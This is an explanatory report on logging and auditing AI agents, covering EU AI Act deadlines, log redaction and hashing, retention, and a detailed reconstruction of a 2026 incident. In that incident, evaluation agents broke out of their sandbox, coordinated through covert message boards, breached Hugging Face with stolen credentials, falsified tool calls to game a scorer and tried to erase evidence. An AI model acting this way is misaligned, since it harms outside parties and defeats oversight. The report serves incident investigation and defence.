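The words "under their control" matter for agents because several companies may each hold part of the audit trail. If an agent runs entirely on a vendor's machines, the vendor may have to keep all the logs and the deployer none.

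### When the duties begin

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment did not change Articles 12, 19 or 26. As of October 2026, no agent has to meet these three duties yet.

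A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers will probably argue about whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

The amendment also reworded a duty that could help when tools run on other people's servers. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The rule doesn't mention logs, but the agreement is an obvious place to specify, for example, how long a mail vendor keeps its records and who may see them. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

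### Which agents fall outside?

An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. An agent is also high-risk if it is a product in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

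Alice's assistant, which reads minutes and sends emails, is in neither group, nor are most coding agents. Under the amendment, software that only provides convenience, automation or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act applies mainly through each product's own legislation, so logging rules for a factory robot would have to come from machinery legislation.

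The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat even an agent labelled general-purpose as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the advertising shows the agent ranking job applicants, one line in the terms of service excluding that use is not enough. If Alice's company started using her assistant to rank applicants, the company could take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the assistant's intended purpose.

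These guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter, expects the final version by the end of 2026.

### Guidance and standards still in preparation

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for the US NIST's cybersecurity centre. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would study logging that traces each action to the agent's own identity, and from there to the person who delegated authority to it. It would adapt existing login standards such as OAuth rather than invent new ones.

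The NIST (2026) paper, published on 5 February and listed as a draft, contains questions rather than requirements. NIST invited comments until 2 April on topics that included auditing and non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a party can't credibly deny an action. Current practice is far from that goal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviewed 89 sources, found few documented deployments where people could reliably trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

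The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could settle what Article 12 leaves open. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a developer's post whose title gives the old date, reports that no ISO standard for this was final in May 2026. The July amendment cites the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until a standard is final, providers have to decide for themselves which events to log. The post puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

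### Why a complete log is dangerous

Suppose Alice asks her assistant why a report won't load, and the assistant reads a settings file that contains the database password. If the harness logs the whole result, anyone who can read the log can open the database. MITRE lists this weakness as CWE-532, the insertion of sensitive information into a log file.

Append-only storage makes the mistake worse. If object lock protects the log for a year, nobody can remove the password until then, so the company has to change it. That fix isn't available if the log contains an email with Bob's medical history. The locked log should therefore store references in place of such content, like the "blob" values in the sample records, so that the company can still delete the content.

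The University of Texas at Austin forbids logging passwords, certificates and personally identifiable information, including telephone numbers and addresses. The ban is right for passwords and certificates, which an investigator almost never needs. But if applied literally to an audit trail, it could also exclude the user's name and the recipient of an email.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more flexible. It covers nearly every agent's log, including logs outside the AI Act, because even Alice's user name is personal data. A company may process only the personal data that a stated purpose requires (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). A company that logs calls to investigate misuse can easily justify keeping Bob's address for some months, but would struggle to justify keeping the full text of everyone's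 emails for ten years.

For high-risk systems, the company should decide what to leave out before it writes the log. Article 26(6) covers whatever logs the system generates automatically, so a deployer that records whole documents may have to keep them for six months unless data protection law requires it to delete them sooner.

### Ways to keep less

| Method | What an investigator can still do | Main weakness |
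|---|---|---|
| Remove the field | See that the call took place | Nobody can recover the content |
| Encrypt it | Read it with the key | Anyone who gets the key can read it too |
| Keep a plain hash | Check a copy from elsewhere | Anyone can guess short values |
| Keep a keyed hash | Check a copy, with the key | Anyone who gets the key can guess short values |
| Keep full content only for risky tools | Read the emails and commands | Developers must predict which tools will matter |

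Removal works well when a secret has its own field, such as `password`. It works less well when the secret is in the middle of a shell command, because the harness has to search for patterns and will miss secrets in unfamiliar formats. A better design keeps the secret out of the model's text. The model writes a placeholder, and the harness logs the call and then inserts the real credential. This doesn't help with secrets in files that the agent reads, so tool results need a separate filter. The harness should also mark each removal, because an investigator could otherwise mistake a removed value for an empty one.

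If the content is encrypted, the harness should hold only a public key, which can encrypt content but can't decrypt it. An attacker who takes over the harness then can't read the content already in the store. If each record has its own decryption key, destroying that key makes every copy of the record unreadable, including those in backups.

Emails, payments and shell commands are obvious candidates for logging in full, but tools that read text can also be risky. The attack on the coding agent that Chen and colleagues describe began with the text of an issue. Darinor's blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) suggests keeping a hash of everything the model received and full copies of whatever would be hard to reconstruct, such as search results and the agent's stored memories. This would preserve more evidence of prompt injection. A company could combine the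 two approaches and keep the content of reads for a shorter time than the content of emails.

### Reversing the hash of a telephone number

Suppose the assistant gets a tool that sends text messages, and the harness logs a SHA-256 hash of each ten-digit number. Nobody can calculate the number from the hash directly, but anyone who has the log can try every number:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

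def find_number(logged_hash):
    for n in range(10**10):
        number = f"{n:010}"
        if sha256(number.encode()).hexdigest() == logged_hash:
            return number
```

A modern graphics card can calculate more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so a version of this program written for one would try all 10 billion possibilities in under ten seconds. The same attack works on dates of birth, salaries, and email addresses from a known list. It would fail on the full minutes of a meeting unless the attacker already had most of the text.

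Some developers add a salt, a random value stored beside the hash. A salt stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for all records, but the attacker can read the salt in the log and try the 10 billion numbers again for each record.

A keyed hash also depends on a secret that is not in the log:

```python
import hashlib
import hmac

tag = hmac.new(key, number.encode(), hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
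```

If `key` is 32 random bytes, an attacker without it can't check a guessed telephone number against a tag, because the tag depends on which of about 10⁷⁷ possible keys the harness used. An attacker who takes over the harness could get the key, so if that is a risk, a separate service should hold the key and calculate the tags.

The same phone number always gives the same tag under one key, so an investigator can see that two messages went to the same person. An attacker who can read the log and influence the assistant can also test a suspected number by getting the assistant to text it and comparing the new tag with the old ones. This would be far too slow for 10 billion numbers but would work for ten. Changing the key every month limits the comparison to that month's messages. The tags remain personal data under the GDPR for a company that holds the key.

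Guessing can also recover erased content. When a company deletes content from a hash chain that allows deletion, the content's hash stays in the log. If the content was a telephone number hashed on its own, anyone with the log can hash possible numbers until one matches. The harness can prevent this by hashing the content together with 32 random bytes, storing those bytes with the content, and deleting both together.

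### How much space does a log take?

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each makes 200 calls a day, and the log takes 5 kilobytes per call:

```text
1,000 agents × 200 calls × 5 kB = 1,000,000 kB = 1 GB a day
```

Six months of records would take about 183 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, so storage cost is a poor reason to leave the user or the policy decision out of the log.

Full content takes more space. If each call also returned a 200-kilobyte document, the same agents would produce another 40 GB a day, or about 7.3 terabytes in six months. The total grows even faster if the harness saves everything the model received before each call, because each copy repeats all the earlier results. In a session of 50 calls that each add 10 kilobytes, the copies would total about 12.8 megabytes, for only 0.5 megabytes of unique text. The harness can avoid this by storing each result once and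 referring to it by its identifier.

### How long should a company keep the records?

A company needs the records for at least as long as it takes to notice an incident and secure the evidence. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can't use them to answer a client who asks in January about an email from October.

Logs may disappear sooner than a company expects. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations of employees who used AI tools without permission. She says firewall records of connections to AI services, often the clearest evidence of what left the company, usually disappear first. Many times, a client has spent three days looking for logs, then reported that it couldn't find them or had never stored them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*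 finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't show that those policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

The model provider's copy is not a dependable backup. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default retention period for its API is 30 days, or zero for customers whose terms exclude retention. A company that discovers a problem after two months would have only its own records.

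Alice's company could keep the basic records for a year, the encrypted text of emails and commands for six months, and the contents of files for 30 days. These periods are a judgement, and a company that usually discovers problems late should choose longer ones. Alice's company should also test whether it can still retrieve records that are near the end of each period.

Automatic deletion has to stop for the affected sessions as soon as anyone suspects an incident, or evidence will still be lost during the investigation. The amended AI Act also allows the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the Act, to order companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check their compliance.

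## What have investigators learned from agent records?

Once a company has stopped automatic deletion, it can investigate what its agents did. Several incidents in 2026 tested how much agent records help with this. The largest was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Few people have experience with such investigations, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety.

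### The steps of an investigation

Suppose a client complains to Alice's company that a competitor has seen the minutes of a confidential meeting. The company could investigate in five steps.

1. Preserve the records. The company copies the logs of the harness, the mail gateway and the machine that holds the files.
2. Find the runs concerned. The gateway's log contains one email to the competitor, with a call identifier that the harness assigned in session s-31.
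3. Build one timeline from all the capture points. The harness's log shows a shell command before the email, and the operating system's log shows which files the command opened.
4. Tie each action to an agent. The command ran in the container for session s-31, so another agent on the same machine didn't open the files.
5. Ask about purpose. The transcript may show that Alice requested the email, that a planted instruction did, or that the model confused two addresses.

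Investigators consider an agent's purpose last because an investigator who starts with a theory is likely to collect only the records that fit it, and can easily waste days explaining an action that another agent took.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the evidence that investigators need to identify causes. They don't use these five steps, but their list fits them well:

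| Step | Evidence from Ezell and colleagues' list |
|---|---|
| Preserve | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and parsers |
| Find the runs | Session and user identifiers, exact model and system version |
| Build a timeline | Timestamps, tool errors, the tool's state before, during and after the call |
| Tie actions to agents | Identifiers for each model and component, how the agent got access to the tool |
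| Ask about purpose | Prompts, outside text the model read, its reasoning, its actions |

Transcripts alone can't explain every incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator would need a log of those changes to consider that explanation, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep one for every model version.

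Public information can reveal little about the cause of an incident. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. The model may have failed to distinguish the instructions from the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public advisories are consistent with both explanations, which probably call for different fixes. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which explanation is correct.

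### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, without open access to the internet. They found a way to the internet through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they also used the server to post messages to one another.

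According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents then used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could explain the attack on Hugging Face from its own records alone. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging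 Face the next day.

Its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier.

| Date | What staff or monitoring found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using such boards |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
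| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, and an intruder's account on the server | OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials |
| 19 July | Suspicious internal activity | OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents had built a new message board by the end of 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The responders on 27 June had read the right records, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant, a problem that more logging would not have fixed.

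### How long do incidents go unnoticed?

OpenAI detected suspicious activity eight days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations dating back to April, at least two months earlier. The access to Australia's Medicare portal took place on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The last two intervals both exceed a 30-day retention period, although they measure different things, since a company may know about an incident long before it tells anyone.

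The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs from July 2026, a much smaller set. Because the total is known, readers can calculate that about 8% of the runs were affected. Affected runs averaged almost two such actions each, so a count of actions alone would have made the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

### What did the outside investigators receive?

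OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their evidence changed a great deal between the first visit and the last.

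| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million | First draft, with strong doubts about completeness |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same 1.2 million | Evidence that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same 1.2 million | Nearly complete transcripts, and the discovery of falsified tool calls |

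The 1.2 million entries were names of folders on the server, and the agents used these names as text messages. Agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the entries made up a smaller number of messages and files, more than 70,000 in total.

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether that set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the set for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

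For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 of them to the exact tool calls that wrote them, and found the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because some ended too early and others had gaps where an agent's container had reset.

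The test was convincing and took little effort, and any investigator with two capture points can use it. The investigation also shows the danger of selecting records by what one expects to find. If it had ended after the second visit, the investigators would have missed the falsified tool calls.

### A timeline without timestamps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them.

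The investigators looked for tool results that included the time, for example because an agent had asked its computer for the date. They assumed that all transcript entries between two such results took equally long. If entry 100 showed 12:00 and entry 120 showed 12:10, they would place entry 105 at 12:02:30.

METR checked the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are worst where known times are rare. METR also got exact times from OpenAI for 20 actions, and where it had estimated those times, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

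METR's timestamps are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not always to tell which of two agents found something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread, though METR can't rule out that its timestamps are wrong. If each record had included a `time` field, METR wouldn't have had to work out the times itself.

### Which agent wrote which message?

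Agents on the board chose their own names, and nothing stopped an agent from posting under someone else's. The investigators were at first unsure whether a name always belonged to the same agent. They mistook "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The nearly complete transcripts let investigators trace a message back to the tool call that created it, which is much better evidence of who sent it than a name signed in the text. The signed names were mostly reliable, with some exceptions. On 13 July, for example, one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Other agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, agents had published keys under 19 names and sent 429 signed messages. These signatures could show that two messages came from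 the holder of the same key, but not which run held it.

Messages on the board also filled gaps in the transcripts. After a container reset, an agent lost its recent memory and the transcript lost the same stretch of activity, but the messages remained. In one transcript, the agent mentions in its reasoning messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

### Reading a thousand transcripts with a model

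Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

For each question, such as whether an agent had tried to deceive a person, the model went through every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve such sweeps. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some transcripts, and wrote a summary. The investigators read selected passages themselves, mostly ones the models had pointed out.

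The investigators could check only a small part of the results. The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and both the analysis and the messages it described were hard to understand. In two sweeps about agents' teamwork, the investigators ran out of time to read much of the output.

The checks they did make give some idea of the errors:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the authors of 15 messages about the attack | The analysis found 3, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found 6 in the same transcripts |
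| Find agents that considered warning a person | 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real |
| Find transcripts with falsified tool calls | 96 found, but the sweep missed several known cases |
| Find agents that wanted to tamper with their transcripts | At least 20% under a narrow reading of the question, about 50% in earlier, looser estimates |

The analysis agents also made less predictable mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that sorted messages by project couldn't reliably separate attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the report combines the two.

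None of these figures shows what share of relevant passages the sweeps missed. To estimate that share, people would have to label random passages without seeing the model's labels, then compare the two sets. The investigators read some random passages but don't report such a comparison. METR expects that errors remain, and thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found. It also says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help.

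GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation, so some of the transcripts it read were its own. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

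The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but don't claim they would have detected any. Having a second model from another company read the same random sample would have been a useful but imperfect check, since two models can miss the same things.

### How many agents took part?

The figure of about 700 comes from one of the twelve sweeps. That sweep counted every agent that attacked Hugging Face's systems or clearly tried to help the attack, such as by searching the internet for exposed credentials. An agent that only searched for credentials therefore counts the same as one that ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

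More than half of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. By the afternoon of 11 July, most messages concerned Hugging Face, as did about 90% of those the model rated as very important.

These numbers are consistent with each other, but all depend on the same model's reading. They seem good enough to show that most agents on the board joined in, but not to distinguish 650 participants from 750. They also can't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators received transcripts only of those that had come across the board.

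### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

METR concluded in August that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) had reported a simpler motive in July, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's report, released the same day as METR's findings, similarly says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks.

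The argument for METR's view starts with the fact that the agents could already produce the right answer to any task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw, and the agents on the board had often received one of these. But within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, and one of them had confirmed the method against a real flag.

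The agents hesitated to submit these answers because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check and would have accepted the flags. But from the evening of 9 July until the attack, most activity on the board was about how to fool this imaginary scorer. Some agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

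An agent that was only looking for answers would have had little reason to continue once it had a flag. The messages show what information the agents had and the transcripts show what they did next, so this point doesn't depend on trusting the agents' own explanations. Nobody could have inferred the motive from Hugging Face's logs, because a search for answers would look the same there as a search for information about the scorer.

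The investigators also had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack:

| Apparent reason | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
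| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the early reading was incomplete rather than wrong. When limited to one main reason per agent, the model labeled about 60% of the agents with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or other runs. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might look for records of other runs to learn about the scorer.

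Written reasoning can be false, as GPT-5.5's account of its own tool call was, but there is some reason to give it more weight here. The agents tried to disguise their actions from the scorer but seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning. A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The reasoning was also often unflattering. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

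The records are less clear about whether the agents were hiding from people. In the sweeps, agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but there were only weak signs that they intended to deceive humans. The finding about deception deserves more caution because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to read other agents charitably.

### Tool calls that never ran

About 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls that did not happen as recorded. Some agents had gained control of the part of the system that runs commands and could make it return a false result or run a different command from the one in the transcript.

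In one test, an agent requested a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted that the command had returned at once. Encoding would not have prevented this, because the transcript accurately recorded the request and a false reply.

The agents wanted to use this method to fake a legitimate-looking solution. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, and the preparation for them was visible in the transcripts. METR concedes that a fully successful falsification might leave no trace, but considers one unlikely because it would expect to find some partly successful attempts as well, and it found none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches that missed even some of the crude tests.

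Many agents also tried to delete evidence afterwards. They could edit log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded its transcripts through a different mechanism, so these edits did not affect them. Several agents realised this and wrote that the files they could reach were not the "source of truth". The investigators found no case where an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript.

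Detecting falsified results takes more than a separate copy of the transcript. It requires a record of which commands actually ran, and that record would have to come from outside the virtual machine, because the agents had broken out of their containers and into the machine itself.

### What could the investigators not establish?

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran Artifactory, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators saw several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in an important way, but they can't rule it out.

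OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July, but the investigators received only one transcript from before the server's replacement. They therefore couldn't examine how the earlier message boards had developed, or whether agents had learned the habit in training.

Investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect some outside process ended the runs. The agents probably had no chance to submit their answers, so nobody knows whether their plans for cheating would have worked.

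The investigators also could not run the internal research model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible safety measure, but Ezell and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and environment. The investigators therefore could not change one condition, such as the impossible tasks, and see whether the agents still attacked.

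The agreed scope did not cover other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation should cover such questions and could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

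The two August reports still differ on at least one basic detail. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board. METR describes an agent that found and posted two working credentials that morning. OpenAI and METR may be counting different things or describing different agents, but an outside reader would need the transcripts to find out.
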